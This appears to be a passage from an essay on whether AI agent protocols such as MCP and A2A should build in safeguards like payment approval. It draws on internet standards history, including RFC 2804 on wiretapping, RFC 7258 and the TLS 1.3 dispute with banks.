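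Sullivan cites the history of Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival family of network standards whose backers seemed to want a complete design that everyone accepted before anyone built anything. Sullivan explains that the Internet's engineers shipped first and won because people discover which compromises a technology needs by doing the work. At the Vienna meeting, Stephen Farrell similarly argued that the authorisation details agents would pass along a chain were very complicated, that nobody had shown software could handle them safely, and that the IETF might do better to wait for a proof of concept and then fill the gaps. Rachmany suggested that what the proponents called fragmentation might just be early experimentation.

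MCP's short history gives the argument some support. In July 2026 the maintainers deprecated sampling, the feature that lets servers use the host's model. If they had written a long set of binding approval rules for sampling in 2024, developers would have spent two years building approval screens for a feature that is now deprecated.

But waiting can also lock in practices. Ten Oever and colleagues describe how a dominant company's choices can become a de facto standard that everyone building on its technology has to follow. If the largest host makes "always allow" the default for payments, smaller hosts may copy it and hotels may design their booking flows around it. By the time a standards body feels ready, that default could be as hard to change as a bad rule.

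Some early rules also last longer than others. MCP requires clients to show which server is making a request and to offer a way to decline. That rule remained after the July 2026 change in how servers make requests, because it concerned what the user can see and refuse. MCP would have had to drop a rule tied to the old session when it removed the session.

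## The case for building safeguards into protocols

If a standard has no rule about approval, the company that makes the host usually decides whether the traveller gets to approve the Vienna booking. People who want safeguards in protocols start from this observation, which is older than AI agents. They then have to show why a standard should decide instead.

### Power that nobody planned

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that machines and technical systems can "embody specific forms of power and authority". One of his examples was a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. The machine was expensive and suited large farms, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not think anyone had plotted against the small farms. He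 also saw "an obvious wisdom" in the rival view that what matters is the social or economic system around a technology, but he wanted people to examine the technology too.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig applied a similar idea to the internet in the magazine essay *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*. The internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, move data regardless of what it contains or who sent it. Lessig called this code "neutral about the data, and ignorant about the user". A government can't easily enforce a law against a sender it can't identify, so this neutral design shifted power from governments to users.

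Winner and Lessig give good reasons to reject the claim that a protocol without rules on conduct takes no side, but they don't show which side a protocol should take. A2A could have no rule on approval, require the traveller's approval for every payment, or require agents to reveal the highest price the traveller would pay. The first design favours the host's maker, the second the traveller and the third the hotel. Because all three take a side, the fact that a design does so is no reason to prefer it to the others. Someone could accept everything Winner and Lessig say and still prefer the first design because it lets travellers choose among hosts with different rules.

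The burden of proof now falls on both sides. Supporters of adding to a protocol still have to justify the additions, which take effort and can go wrong, but supporters of leaving them out have to defend the effects of that choice as well. Lessig's book *Code* also leaves the choice of values to lawyers, policymakers and "especially citizens", according to *Code Version 2.0*, Harvard Law School's description of the second edition. The book therefore gives little support to the idea that a protocol's maintainers should choose alone.

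### Whose interests come first

The Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF on the internet's long-term design, has proposed that IETF decisions should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. Nottingham set out the argument in *RFC 8890*, "The Internet is for End Users", which the board published in August 2020. End users are people, including those whose software acts for them, such as the traveller. Nottingham quotes the line "The Internet isn't value-neutral, and neither is the IETF" from the IETF's 2004 mission statement, which also disclaims any power to police standards.

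RFC 8890 represents the board's consensus, but it is informational and no working group has to follow it. Nottingham asks designers to identify the communities a decision will affect and go to them, instead of waiting for them to join a mailing list. The RFC also uses the web browser as a model. A browser gives each website only limited access to the visitor's computer, and people can switch browsers if theirs serves them badly. Many smart home devices have no equivalent, because they work only with their maker's opaque software. MCP's host is closer to the browser, since it keeps the full conversation and gives each server only what that server needs.

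However, favouring users doesn't always mean adding to a protocol. Nottingham asked at the Vienna meeting why the endpoints couldn't manage an agent's context themselves.

The human rights guidelines have less official weight. RFC 8280 (2017) and its update, *RFC 9620* (Grover and ten Oever, 2024), came from a research group in the Internet Research Task Force, a sister organisation of the IETF. *RFC 9620* states that it is neither an IETF product nor a standard. The guidelines offer designers questions rather than rules. One question is what consent mechanism a protocol requires before it exposes personal data and, if it has none, whether the designers expect something outside the protocol to handle consent. For a passport number sent over A2A, the answer would mostly be "outside the protocol". Writing that down wouldn't protect the traveller, but someone would have to explain why the protocol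 leaves consent out.

The W3C has gone further by endorsing its principles as an organisation. In December 2024 it published the *Ethical Web Principles* as the first W3C Statement, a status for documents it has formally reviewed and endorsed but does not intend as standards. The architecture group's draft of the principles commits designers to putting benefits for web users ahead of those for developers, content providers, browser makers and advertisers. W3C says the group also checks new proposals against values such as privacy and accessibility in its design reviews, so the principles are applied regularly.

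The *Privacy Principles* (2025), another Statement endorsed by W3C and its members, is more specific. It says that designers of web interfaces should minimise the data that sites need to request to carry out a user's goals. A hotel that needs to know only whether a guest is an adult shouldn't have to request a date of birth. The Statement also sets duties for "user agents", the browsers and other software that stand between a person and the web, including loyalty to the user even against the interests of the software's maker. If AI hosts had the same duty of loyalty, a host that ranked Vienna hotels by the commission they paid would violate it.

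Some W3C members objected to the principles. One formal objection, filed in December 2023, was that they concerned the conduct of competing businesses and that new duties of this kind should be left to elected lawmakers. W3C (2024) recorded another dispute over whether to describe billing advertisers as "ancillary" to a visitor's goals. The objector replied that advertising pays for most free content. A W3C council convened to hear objections overruled one objection in 2025, and the published text still lists billing advertisers as ancillary, while acknowledging that it can keep a site in business. Putting users first doesn't settle this dispute, because users want both privacy and free articles.

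These documents show that two major standards organisations considered neutrality between values as a general aim and declined to adopt it, although none of the documents governs MCP or A2A. The IETF has also acted on that view, most clearly in RFC 7258, which treats mass surveillance as an attack.

### How agents differ from earlier software

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) identifies two differences between agents and earlier systems. Unlike a chatbot, which interacts only with its user, an agent can act on the world, for example by buying a flight. It can also adapt to a request that leaves much unsaid, whereas traditional software needs fully specified instructions.

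For decades, stock exchanges have acted on orders sent by software, but a programmer decided beforehand what would trigger an order and could test the rule. The traveller's agent receives "two nights in Vienna" and chooses the hotel, the room and the cancellation terms. The traveller may never have considered the action the agent takes, so there is more reason to check it just before it happens.

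Delegation also makes it harder to know who wanted the action. The traveller's agent might create a second agent to compare prices and a third to make the booking. An OAuth token can show that one of them has access to a particular account. But as Chan and colleagues point out, it cannot link an agent's activity across different companies, or link sub-agents to the agent that created them. The company that runs the traveller's agent may also never see the damage if that agent passes malicious instructions to another company's agent.

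People use agents so that they don't have to watch each step. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, says that once agents operate in real environments, it matters whether their actions "remain bounded, inspectable, and recoverable". For the booking, this would mean a spending limit the agent can't exceed, a record the traveller can read afterwards, and a way to cancel or get a refund. The review argues that protocols help by making permissions, identity, execution records and boundaries of responsibility explicit.

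Some safeguards also need every party's support. A spending limit that the traveller's agent sends to the hotel group has no effect further down the chain if the hotel group's agent doesn't pass it on with the job. No company can fix that in its own product. Chan and colleagues note that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas tools for reviewing or undoing an agent's actions can help even if few companies adopt them. The need for cooperation is therefore a good reason to standardise how agents pass on identities and limits, but a weak reason to require an approval screen, which any host can build alone.

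The better reason to require the screen is that some companies may not want to build it. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies could hesitate to let users limit activities that earn the company money, such as purchases or viewing advertisements. They compare this with social media companies that have not let users turn down sensationalist content, even though this would make their products more usable. They leave open whether the market will provide enough oversight of agents. A compulsory screen could still fail if it appeared before every trivial action, because people ignore warnings that come too often.

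### Shared systems outside the agent

Much AI safety research tries to change the agent itself, for example by training it to follow instructions and resist attacks. Chan and colleagues propose adding "agent infrastructure", technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with the world. They compare training to driving lessons and infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts, which good drivers still need. A hotel, for example, may want assurances about an agent whose training it can't inspect.

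Attribution, one of the infrastructure's three functions, would connect an action to an agent, a user or another responsible party. It could start with identity binding, which authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to the agent or its actions. Certificates could add claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use, and an agent ID could hold all this information. The hotel could learn only that a real person was responsible, while a trusted intermediary kept the traveller's name in case of a legal dispute.

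The second function is to shape interactions while they happen. A hotel group could give agents a separate channel, so it could shut them out during an attack and keep serving people. An oversight layer would detect when an action needed review and let the traveller or a trusted automated system reject it. Agents could also use commitment devices, which enforce promises, such as an escrow service that holds the 380 euros until the hotel confirms the room.

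The third function is to detect and remedy harm, through incident reports and "rollbacks" that void or undo an action. If an attacker hijacked the traveller's agent and booked a suite, a rollback could cancel the booking and return the money. Hotels might resist rollbacks because cancellations would make demand harder to predict. Users and developers might also take less care if they could always reverse a mistake, so Chan and colleagues suggest insurance with premiums or deductibles. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature than the rest.

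People who want safeguards disagree about attribution, so a general commitment to protecting users doesn't determine whether agents should identify the people behind them. Grover and ten Oever warn that enabling attribution to individuals is "most likely not consistent with human rights", because a mechanism for finding a few wrongdoers would reduce everyone's privacy. Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding won't suit every use. The intermediary they propose would limit who sees a name, but it would also hold names that attackers could steal and governments could demand.

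Chan and colleagues also offer evidence against waiting for problems to appear. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about where to send traffic, but the protocol has no way to verify that a network has the route it announces. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally brought it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version. A network that switches early bears the cost of upgrading, but much of the benefit arrives only after many others have switched.

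Safeguards can be added successfully after a protocol is in use. W3C began requiring encrypted connections for the feature that lets websites request a user's location after the feature was already in use, according to a note from its Advisory Board (W3C, 2026). A few browser makers could enforce that change, whereas repairing BGP required action from thousands of separate networks. If a few hosts dominate, a rule about what hosts display might be fairly easy to add later. Adding a format for passing authority between companies would be more like repairing BGP.

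Even so, Chan and colleagues don't propose making every safeguard compulsory. They want it to be possible to trace an agent's actions to a responsible person or company, but they would not always require it. They describe infrastructure as "a platform for policies and norms". Linking the agent to the traveller, for example, doesn't determine who pays for a mistaken booking.

### Paternalism

The 2023 objection to W3C's Privacy Principles was that giving browsers more control over privacy settings would intrude on people's personal decisions. Critics could similarly object to safeguards in agent protocols on the grounds that a traveller should be free to use an agent that books without asking.

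The complaint that safeguards are paternalistic is weak against rules that give users a choice. MCP requires hosts to offer a way to decline a server's question, which takes nothing from a person who wants to accept. The complaint is much stronger against a rule that users can't waive, such as a prompt before every payment. W3C openly defends protecting people from some of their own decisions. Under its Privacy Principles, a browser should make it difficult to connect to a site whose authenticity it can't verify, and should prevent its user from consenting to permanent monitoring.

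W3C's justification starts from "automation asymmetry", meaning that a company can collect and process data automatically while the person has to act by hand to stop it. Agents could make this worse, because a hotel's agent could generate offers of breakfast, parking and insurance faster than any traveller could read them. Asking for consent to each offer would add to the traveller's work. W3C therefore favours protective defaults, and says that a shortcut improves autonomy if it brings a decision closer to what the person would have chosen with unlimited time and intellectual ability.

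That is a sensible reason not to tick the insurance box in advance, but applying it requires designers to guess what people would have decided, which varies among travellers. Nottingham concedes that the IETF has no "unique insight" into what is good for end users and concludes that it must consult them. But Nottingham also reports that few people take part until a change affects them in a way they dislike, so designers will still have to do some guessing.

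The best answer to the charge of paternalism is to let principals relax the safeguards that protect only themselves. A standard can, for example, let a traveller knowingly give standing approval for hotels up to 400 euros. Safeguards that cannot be waived are easier to justify when someone else bears the risk. A traveller may choose to skip a confirmation prompt, but that choice does not entitle the agent to share a companion's passport number.

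### False assurance

A traveller who learns that a host conforms to a standard with consent rules may assume it is safe to let the host pay. If nobody has checked that the host conforms, the label could do more harm than no label. Chan and colleagues recount that TRUSTe, which later became TrustArc, often certified websites' privacy practices without carrying out any checks. They also cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, which found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, possibly because sites with something to hide had the most to gain from a seal of approval.

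Chan and colleagues respond that certificates should contain only claims that someone can feasibly establish, and that certifiers need oversight. A website's security certificate is useful partly because it certifies only who controls the web address, not whether the site's owner is honest. A payment standard could similarly let a provider verify which host sent an approval without certifying that the host is safe. No certificate can yet usefully guarantee that an agent will never break a safety rule.

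Weak wording can also create false assurance. MCP's overview lists explicit consent before any tool call among its principles, and readers could easily take this for a guarantee if they don't know that a lower-case "must" isn't binding. If the wording used a capitalised MUST, a maker that skipped the consent step and still advertised conformance would be making a false claim, and regulators can act on false claims. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with TRUSTe, which had promised to recertify sites every year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times.

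## The case for standard mechanisms with the policy left open

A protocol could define how agents record and send a choice without making the choice for anyone. A2A, for example, might have a standard record of approval containing an amount, the cancellation terms and an expiry date. The same record would work whether a traveller insists on approving every payment, a company's travel office gives a month's approval for all hotels under 400 euros, or a regulator forbids standing approvals for consumers.

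Supporters of this position agree with advocates of neutrality that engineers shouldn't settle disputes about conduct, and with advocates of safeguards that companies need a shared format to pass limits and approvals to one another.

### Designing for disagreement

*Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2002; journal version 2005) sets out the theory behind this position. The internet's creators and early users shared a goal, but its later users did not. Music fans wanted to swap recordings and rights holders wanted to stop them. Internet providers had to connect their networks while competing for customers. Clark and colleagues called this "the tussle" and expected it to continue indefinitely, because each side adapts to the other's latest move.

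"Tussle in Cyberspace" mainly recommends designing for variation in outcome. A design should allow different results in different places, so that people can pursue their disagreements within it. Otherwise they may work around it, as staff did when companies put them behind firewalls and they found ways to tunnel through. People could also get around a rule that someone must click before every agent payment, since a company that found the clicking tedious could write a program to do it.

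The 2002 paper "Tussle in Cyberspace" advises designers to keep disputed matters in separate modules, even where there is no compelling technical reason to do so. Domain names both identify machines and express trademarks, so trademark disputes affect the system that computers use to find each other. Agent protocols could repeat this mistake by combining approval with identity. Suppose an agent books a hotel, and the only proof that the traveller approved the booking is a token containing the traveller's name. Nobody could then change the rules on anonymity without also changing the rules on approval. With a separate approval record, a payment provider could check the spending limit while each country decided whether the hotel gets the traveller's name.

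Email users can pick their own mail server, which disciplines the companies that run the servers, but Clark and colleagues acknowledge that inexperienced users may find such choices a burden. They suggest that other companies might rate services or sell software with the settings already chosen. A traveller faced with twenty approval settings will probably keep the host's defaults, so the host may in practice set any policy that the protocol leaves open.

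Clark and colleagues write that "There is no such thing as value-neutral design." What designers include, leave out or keep proprietary can influence how the internet develops and what people on it are motivated to do. In a later passage, about internet providers that charged home customers extra for running a server, they say more cautiously that there "may be" no such thing. Tools that hide the server shift power to the customer, and engineers who see the customer as the weaker party will build them. Clark and colleagues count that decision as part of the tussle, but still tell designers that they are creating "a playing field, not the outcome". These statements are consistent because a design can favour one side and still leave the result open.

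### How an A2A extension works

Extensions are the separate modules of agent protocols. Suppose that hotels and hosts agreed on an A2A extension for payment approval. Under A2A's extensions guide, the Vienna booking would use it as follows:

1. The hotel group's agent declares the extension in its Agent Card by giving its URI, a unique identifier that looks like a web address. The entry can also contain settings and mark the extension as required.
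2. The traveller's agent reads the card. If it supports the extension, it puts the URI in a header called `A2A-Extensions` when it sends the booking request.
3. The approval itself (380 euros, non-refundable, valid until midnight) travels in the request's `metadata`, a place for custom data, under a label based on the same URI.
4. The hotel group's agent activates the extension if it supports it and can otherwise ignore it. Its response SHOULD list the extensions it activated, so the traveller's agent can tell whether the approval rules were in force.

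A2A extensions are inactive unless a client requests them. They can't add fields to A2A's core data structures or new values to its fixed lists, so software that doesn't support an extension can still read the message. An incompatible new version of an extension needs a new URI. If an agent doesn't support the version a client requests, it must not substitute another version.

An A2A extension "MUST NOT provide a way to bypass the agent's primary security controls", and any operations it adds must go through the same login and permission checks as A2A's own. If the hotel group's agent normally requires a login before it shows a guest's booking, an extension can't let callers skip the login by labelling a request "urgent".

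AGNTCY has worked out how this rule would apply to an extension that names the operation a caller wants, which an ordinary A2A request doesn't do. The traveller's agent might declare that it only wants to look up a booking. If the message then asked for a cancellation, the hotel group's agent would refuse or pause for authorisation. The declaration could only narrow what the caller was already allowed to do. If it could widen the caller's authority, an attacker could declare permission to cancel a stranger's booking and the hotel's agent might honour it. As of August 2026, nobody had registered such an extension. An agent that didn't support it would carry on as it does now.

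The no-bypass rule preserves the receiving agent's existing controls but doesn't add new ones. If the hotel group's agent never asks for confirmation before charging a card, an extension has no confirmation step to bypass.

### Extensions in MCP

MCP clients list the extensions they support among the capabilities they send with each request, and servers list theirs when a client requests their capabilities. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool. If the client declares that it can display interactive interfaces, the tool can show a forecast card or a map as well as text. A client that only needs to call tools can ignore extensions, which keeps the core protocol small.

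Core maintainers often took months to review a change, so *Extensions* (Alexander, 2025), the proposal that established the extension system, gave extensions their own version numbers to let them change faster. MCP has since partly reversed this decision. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, experimental extensions can change at any time and beta extensions should rarely break existing software, but stable extensions now change only when the core does. A correction to a stable approval extension would therefore have to wait for the next core revision. Maintainers can also promote an extension into the core, so they could try out a consent rule among volunteers before asking everyone to support it.

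A single extension can leave nearly all the policy to the parties. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) describes a consent protocol that extends both A2A and MCP without changing the core of either. The hotel group would publish its terms in machine-readable form, marking each clause as a permission, a prohibition or an obligation. The traveller's agent would have to record a response to every clause, and could dispute some of them. The hotel's agent would then block only the skills that depend on a disputed clause. The traveller's agent could reject a clause about keeping passport scans and still book the room, unless the hotel had made booking depend on that clause.

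Kadaboina had built a system that recorded which terms of service people accepted, and found that the median user spent under four seconds on the acceptance screen. An agent can at least read the clauses. But the protocol records the agent's consent to the hotel's terms, which the traveller may never see. It also does not assess whether those terms are fair.

### Profiles

Model Context Protocol (2026) states that with extensions "nothing breaks when one side hasn't opted in". That is sensible for interactive charts but not for safeguards. If a host doesn't support payment approval and nothing breaks, the payment goes through without approval unless somebody refuses it.

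An MCP server can reject a client that lacks an extension it needs, and an A2A agent can mark an extension as required and reject requests that don't activate it. A2A's guide advises agents to reserve the required flag for extensions fundamental to their function and security, such as message signing, because the flag shuts out every client without the extension. If only one hotel required payment approval, it might lose bookings to nearby hotels that didn't.

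A profile could solve this problem. It is a document that makes certain optional features of a standard compulsory for a particular group and may fix their settings. A hotel association could require its members to demand the approval extension and to accept only records with an amount and an expiry date. A regulator could impose the same profile on payment providers by law, without any change to A2A. In Brazil's open finance system, participating banks already have to follow FAPI, a stricter profile of OAuth, while others can still use OAuth with its usual options.

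Agent protocols have little support for defining profiles. A2A has "profile extensions", which narrow what messages may contain, for example by requiring structured data in a set format. MCP has no standard way to group extensions into a profile, because Alexander left that for later. A sector would have to publish its own list of extensions and arrange its own testing.

Companies can already buy software to enforce such a list. Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements* describes a gateway component that rejects any incoming A2A request lacking the URIs the gateway's owner has specified, before any payment check runs. A hotel group could use it to make an optional extension compulsory for anyone booking a room. The component checks only that the URI is present and can't confirm that the traveller approved anything.

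Anthropic's handling of MCP connections shows how policy can vary while the protocol stays the same. One official MCP extension lets software log in without a user, and another lets a company's administrators manage access for their staff. Zuplo, which sells software for managing such connections, reports that Claude's connectors don't support the first because every connection requires the user's consent. The exception is the second extension, which is in beta for business customers and lets staff connect without consenting individually. Clark and colleagues wanted this variation in outcome, although Anthropic, which makes the host, decided which options to offer.

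### Optional features often go unused

Companies may not add an optional safeguard if they gain nothing from it. The available adoption figures are patchy, but they give some reason to worry.

In July 2026, all eleven clients in Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix* supported MCP Apps, an extension for interactive charts and forms that had reached general release in January. One supported access managed by a company's administrators, and none supported logins without a user. Volunteers maintain the list, and it lags behind. It did not show the support for company-managed access that Anthropic announced in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*. Every client on the list supports at least one extension, so the list can't show what share of all clients do.

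None of those extensions protects consumers. Elicitation, an optional core feature that lets a server ask the user a question, comes closer. In Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, an alphabetical community list from May 2026, all of the first sixteen clients supported tools, but only one supported elicitation, which had been in the specification for almost a year. Support for MCP Apps was just as rare, so these entries don't show that developers avoid consent features in particular. Sixteen clients chosen alphabetically are also a poor guide to the software most people use.

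There is less evidence about A2A. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 public Agent Cards. A similar search could count how many cards declare an extension and how many mark one as required, though it would miss agents that companies use privately. Some early extensions served the companies that built them. According to Google's *A2A Extensions*, Twilio created one that publishes an agent's response time so that its voice service can pick a suitable agent.

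Anthropic reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, but extensions are off by default in those kits, so the count doesn't measure how often they are used. A better figure would be the share of all agent payments in which both sides had an approval extension active. Comparing that share before and after a regulator or large marketplace made the extension compulsory through a profile would show how much the profile contributed. This objection would fail if use were common without a profile. If use stayed near zero, an optional field would protect travellers little more than no field at all.

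I would expect low use wherever the host's maker pays for a safeguard and only the traveller benefits.

States can change those incentives by law, as some in the US have done for Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that visitors use to ask websites not to sell their data. Leaving the policy open therefore works best where someone outside the protocol is ready to set it.

### Choosing the fields is a value judgement

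Clark and colleagues concede this objection in advance, and it applies even to small details. An approval record that holds only "yes" or "no" can't include limits such as "hotels up to 400 euros, this month". A record that requires a name rules out anonymous approval. Leaving extensions off by default also favours one result, because no approval record exists unless someone switches the extension on.

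The maintainers have less power over these details because others can publish extensions. A2A's governance rules let anyone develop and publish one, and a company can create an MCP extension under a domain name it owns. But MCP's core maintainers have the final say over which extensions become official, and the developers of each software development kit decide which ones to include. An extension without official status or ready-made code will usually spread more slowly.

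A new field can also put pressure on people who would prefer to leave it empty. Suppose A2A added the field hotels wanted for the highest price a traveller would pay. Even if the field were optional, hotels could refuse to quote a price until an agent filled it in. A shared format makes such a demand easier to impose, because every host could already answer it. Designers therefore have to consider who could insist on an answer, and sometimes they should leave the field out.

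This objection shows that standard mechanisms are not neutral. They can still be defended on the weaker claim that a format able to express many policies constrains people less than a rule that imposes one. An approval record with an optional name, amount and expiry date would suit the traveller, the travel office and the regulator, even though they want different things. It would not satisfy someone who thinks no consumer should be able to give standing approval anywhere.

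### Too many extensions can defeat the standard

Ten optional, independent extensions can be combined in 1,024 ways, and two agents can rely only on the extensions they share. Two hotel groups might also publish rival approval extensions, and every host would then have to support both.

Arcade, a company that sells software for connecting agents to tools, argues that MCP's formal extension system could worsen fragmentation, but acknowledges that the problem is older than the system. Developers were already putting whatever they liked into a general-purpose metadata field, with no process for describing it to others. If official extensions were banned, developers would probably go back to doing that.

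Small inconsistencies have already appeared. A2UI is a format that agents use to describe user interfaces. The specification for its A2A extension names the activation header `X-A2A-Extensions`, while A2A's guide names it `A2A-Extensions`. This mismatch may do little harm, because A2UI also works without explicit activation. In a payment extension, a similar mismatch could cause the traveller's agent to act as if a spending limit were in force when the hotel's agent had never activated the extension. The traveller's agent could detect the error from the list of activated extensions in the response, but A2A only recommends sending that list.

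MCP's maintainers group related extensions in shared repositories, partly to keep them from working in incompatible ways. Before an extension can become stable, it needs a conformance test and two independent implementations that work together, one client and one server. An extension that meets these requirements can work between different makers' software, but rival hotel groups can still choose different extensions.

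A profile could make that choice for a whole sector, but fragmentation could then reappear between profiles. An agent that books a flight under an airline profile and a room under a hotel profile may need two approval formats for one trip, and a third if the traveller crosses a border. Sectors could avoid this by sharing one approval format and varying only its settings, such as the spending limit or how long an approval lasts.

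## How the IETF took sides on wiretapping and encryption

The IETF has taken positions on surveillance and encryption since the 1990s, several of them against the wishes of governments. It has never had the power to make anyone use its standards, so its record is a good test of whether a standards body can adopt a value and get others to follow it.

### Strong encryption as a commercial necessity

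At an April 1995 meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, the IETF's steering group asked participants whether standards should support "export-grade" encryption, which was weak enough for US companies to sell abroad. *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (Schiller, 2002) reports an overwhelming consensus for using the best security available, regardless of national policies.

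The steering group (IESG) and the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) gave their reasons a year later in RFC 1984 (IAB and IESG, 1996). They opposed export controls, limits on key length, and key escrow, in which a government or another third party holds a copy of users' decryption keys. They mentioned privacy, but most of their arguments were about commerce and security. They argued that if one government can break a cipher, unfriendly governments will break it too. A store of escrowed keys gives attackers a new target, while serious criminals can encrypt their messages with another system first. And if a government held people's signature keys, a defendant could claim that the government had forged the evidence.

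In 2015, during another public debate about government access to keys, the steering group raised RFC 1984 to a Best Current Practice, the status the IETF gives its agreed guidance. According to the IETF's *Recognising RFC1984 as a BCP* (2015), the group left the text unchanged partly to show that the technical position was the same as in 1996.

### What RFC 2804 refused

The wiretapping question came from a working group that was designing how the parts of an internet telephone switch communicate. Telephone equipment makers had long built in wiretapping features, often because the law required it. The steering group opened the question to everyone in October 1999. Its announcement, *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, asked whether another body would do the work if the IETF refused, and whether the IETF would do it more securely.

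Nearly 500 people joined the mailing list, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Few argued strongly for adding the features and many argued against it, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained in the show of hands. In RFC 2804, the IETF (2000) announced that it had "decided not to consider requirements for wiretapping" when writing standards.

People who want neutral protocols can cite the section headed "Why the IETF does not take a moral position". The IETF's reasons were that its participants did not agree on the morality of wiretapping and that nobody can detect the morality of an act "on the wire". The IETF also considered itself the wrong forum for features that serve the laws of individual countries, because those laws vary so much.

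People who want safeguards can cite both the IETF's decision and the definition of wiretapping behind it. RFC 2804 defines wiretapping as deliberately delivering someone's communication to a third party without the sender or the recipients knowing, when the sender expected it to stay between them. The IETF intentionally left legality out of the definition, so a protocol designer treats a court-ordered tap and a criminal's tap the same way and protects the sender from both.

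The IETF defended this on technical grounds. A wiretap has to work without alerting the sender, so a system that contains one can't guarantee privacy even when the wiretap isn't in use. The extra complexity also makes accidental security flaws more likely. The argument is strong, but it depends on counting unnoticed access as a flaw, and a police force might instead consider a telephone system defective if it can't be tapped.

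RFC 2804 is a poor precedent for neutrality between values. In it, the IETF put the sender's expectation of privacy ahead of the state's wish to listen, though participants did not have to agree on whether wiretapping is wrong. The RFC is also a limited precedent for safeguards, because the IETF only declined to add wiretapping requirements to its standards. A rule that hosts must ask before paying would go further by giving software makers a new duty.

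The refusal also did not stop anyone from building wiretaps. The IETF wanted companies to publish their designs so that others could look for flaws, and Cisco published its design in RFC 3924, written by Baker, Foster and Sharp and dated October 2004 (Baker, 2005, *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*). Fred Baker had chaired the IETF when it issued RFC 2804. The steering group added a note to Cisco's document referring IETF readers to RFC 2804 for why such designs are vendor-specific and not a topic for standardisation.

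### Compulsory to build, optional to use

RFC 3365 turned the Danvers consensus into a requirement. Designers often objected that their protocol was only for protected networks, such as those inside a company. Schiller replied that such protocols tend to end up on the open internet, and that by the time anyone notices, it is too late to add security. Software makers therefore MUST build in strong security, but users, including whole companies, may turn it off.

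The appropriate kind of security also depends on the application. In Schiller's example, a system that controls a building's heating doesn't need to keep a command to open a vent secret, but it should check that the command came from someone entitled to send it.

An approval step in a payment protocol could follow the same model, but the web's experience suggests that this may have limited effect. By August 2017, all the major browsers and web servers had supported HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, for many years. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) reports a scan of the million most popular sites that month, which found that HTTPS worked on about 60% of the top 10,000 and only 45% of the rest. The paper attributes the low figure to HTTPS being optional instead of the default. Each site owner had to decide to use it, get a certificate and configure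 the server.

### Surveillance as a technical attack

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The IETF debated its response at a meeting that November. In May 2014 it published RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), which recorded the consensus that protocol designers should mitigate such monitoring "where possible".

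In a six-page document, the IETF defined an attack as behaviour that subverts the intent of the communicating parties without their agreement. The definition ignores motive because a spy agency, an advertiser and a criminal can all use the same techniques, and a protocol can't block one while admitting another. This let engineers who disagreed about intelligence agencies agree about protocols, though not easily. *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations*, a collection of separate essays by Farrell, Badii and colleagues, reports that the final round of comments on the document ran to more than 1,000 emails.

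RFC 7258 places few formal requirements on designers. They don't have to write a new section or adopt any particular measure, but they need a good answer if someone asks how they considered pervasive monitoring. Farrell and Tschofenig also accepted that countermeasures should not make networks unmanageable, and that the IETF does not control what people deploy. The next version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, soon tested both limits.

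### The banks and TLS 1.3

Older versions of TLS offered a method called RSA key exchange. The browser generated a secret, encrypted it with the server's public key and sent it over, and both sides derived the session's keys from it. Anyone with the server's private key could recover the secret and read the session, even from an old recording. Companies relied on this for what engineers call passive decryption. They gave a monitoring device their servers' private keys and a copy of the traffic, and the device could read everything without sitting in the path of the connection.

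TLS 1.3 normally uses ephemeral Diffie-Hellman instead. The browser and the server each create a temporary secret for the session, exchange values calculated from those secrets, and use them to compute a shared key that neither sends. The long-term key only proves the server's identity. Someone who steals it later can't decrypt sessions recorded earlier, a property known as forward secrecy. The company's monitoring device can't decrypt them either, for the same reason.

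The working group removed RSA key exchange from its draft in mid-2014, according to Rapid7 (2016), a security company. The banks objected in September 2016. On behalf of BITS, an industry group representing about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies, Andrew Kennedy asked the working group to delay the standard until it had a workable alternative. He explained that banks decrypted their internal traffic to find malware, trace faults and detect fraud, and that the law required them to keep some employees' communications in readable form. Monitoring software on each computer would be a poor substitute, he wrote, because the supervised employee controls the computer and might get around the software.

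Kenny (2016), a participant on the group's mailing list, answered "no" and added, "We're trying to build a more secure internet." The group was on its fifteenth draft and had removed RSA key exchange about a dozen drafts earlier.

The banks had a reasonable case. They owned the servers and had legal duties, and much of the monitoring protected their customers. But a protocol can't distinguish a bank's monitoring device from a spy's. Farrell and Tschofenig had made the same point about motive. The working group's decision shifted the burden of lawful monitoring to the companies that wanted it.

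Supporters of passive decryption then turned to ETSI, a European standards body with more than 850 member organisations. One engineer wrote in the mailing-list thread *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management* that the IETF had considered the idea for more than a year and found no consensus even to start work. ETSI published its own variant of TLS, called "enterprise TLS", in October 2018. The server reuses one Diffie-Hellman key instead of creating a new one for each connection, so a device with a copy of that key can decrypt the traffic. ETSI (2018) argued that companies needed this where they control both ends of a connection, and that without it they might have to fall back on older, less secure protocols.

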